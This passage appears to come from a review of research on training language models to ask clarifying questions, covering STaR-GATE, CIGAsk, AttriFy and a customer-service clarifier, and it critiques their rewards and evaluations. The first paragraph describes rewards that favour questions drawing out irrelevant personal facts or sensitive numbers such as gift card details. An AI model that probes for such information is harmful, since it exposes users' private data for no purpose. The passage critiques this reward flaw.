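None of these rewards includes a penalty for what the user has to reveal. In *STaR-GATE*, Zara is an astrophysicist who sails to relax and has been getting mysterious letters. GPT-4's ideal advice for her job interview mentions both the sailing and the letters. A question that draws out either fact makes that answer more probable, so the training rewards it, even though neither fact has much to do with the interview. Deng and colleagues' clarifier is likewise rewarded when the customer gives a gift card number, and the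 reward would be the same if the agent could have looked the number up. A prompt that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison includes an instruction not to request phone or ID numbers. A reward could similarly penalize questions more when they request sensitive information.

Tests on new kinds of questions give mixed results. CIGAsk, trained on financial tables, kept its general knowledge and asked for clarification on only 5.6% of questions in one trivia collection and 9.4% in a collection of Google searches. Li and colleagues present these low rates as restraint, but 9.4% may be far too low, because the searches come from the collection behind AmbigQA, whose annotators judged more than half of the questions ambiguous. The researchers retrained the model for each of the paper's other two clarification benchmarks.

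Models also played the users in the tests of STaR-GATE, future-turn preferences, CIGAsk, AskBench and the agent clarifier, so those results don't show how people would respond. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) tested a clarification system with 32 people, but the researchers designed when it should ask instead of training it to decide. The system, AttriFy, helps people turn a loose quality such as the "originality" of an essay into something a program can measure. It estimates how many interpretations a description allows and asks questions when there are many. In an earlier study, the researchers found that people largely agree on which descriptions are more open to interpretation. Compared with an ordinary language model, AttriFy changed only some parts of how people built their measures.

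Holter and colleagues also point out that people sometimes discover what they mean only when they see how a system has applied their words. Someone might ask for the most original essays, see a list of odd writing styles, and realise they wanted new ideas. CIGAsk, STaR-GATE and Deng and colleagues' method all calculate rewards from an answer or goal that the researchers set beforehand. For a request like this one, the researchers could not set an answer or goal until the user had seen the first attempt.
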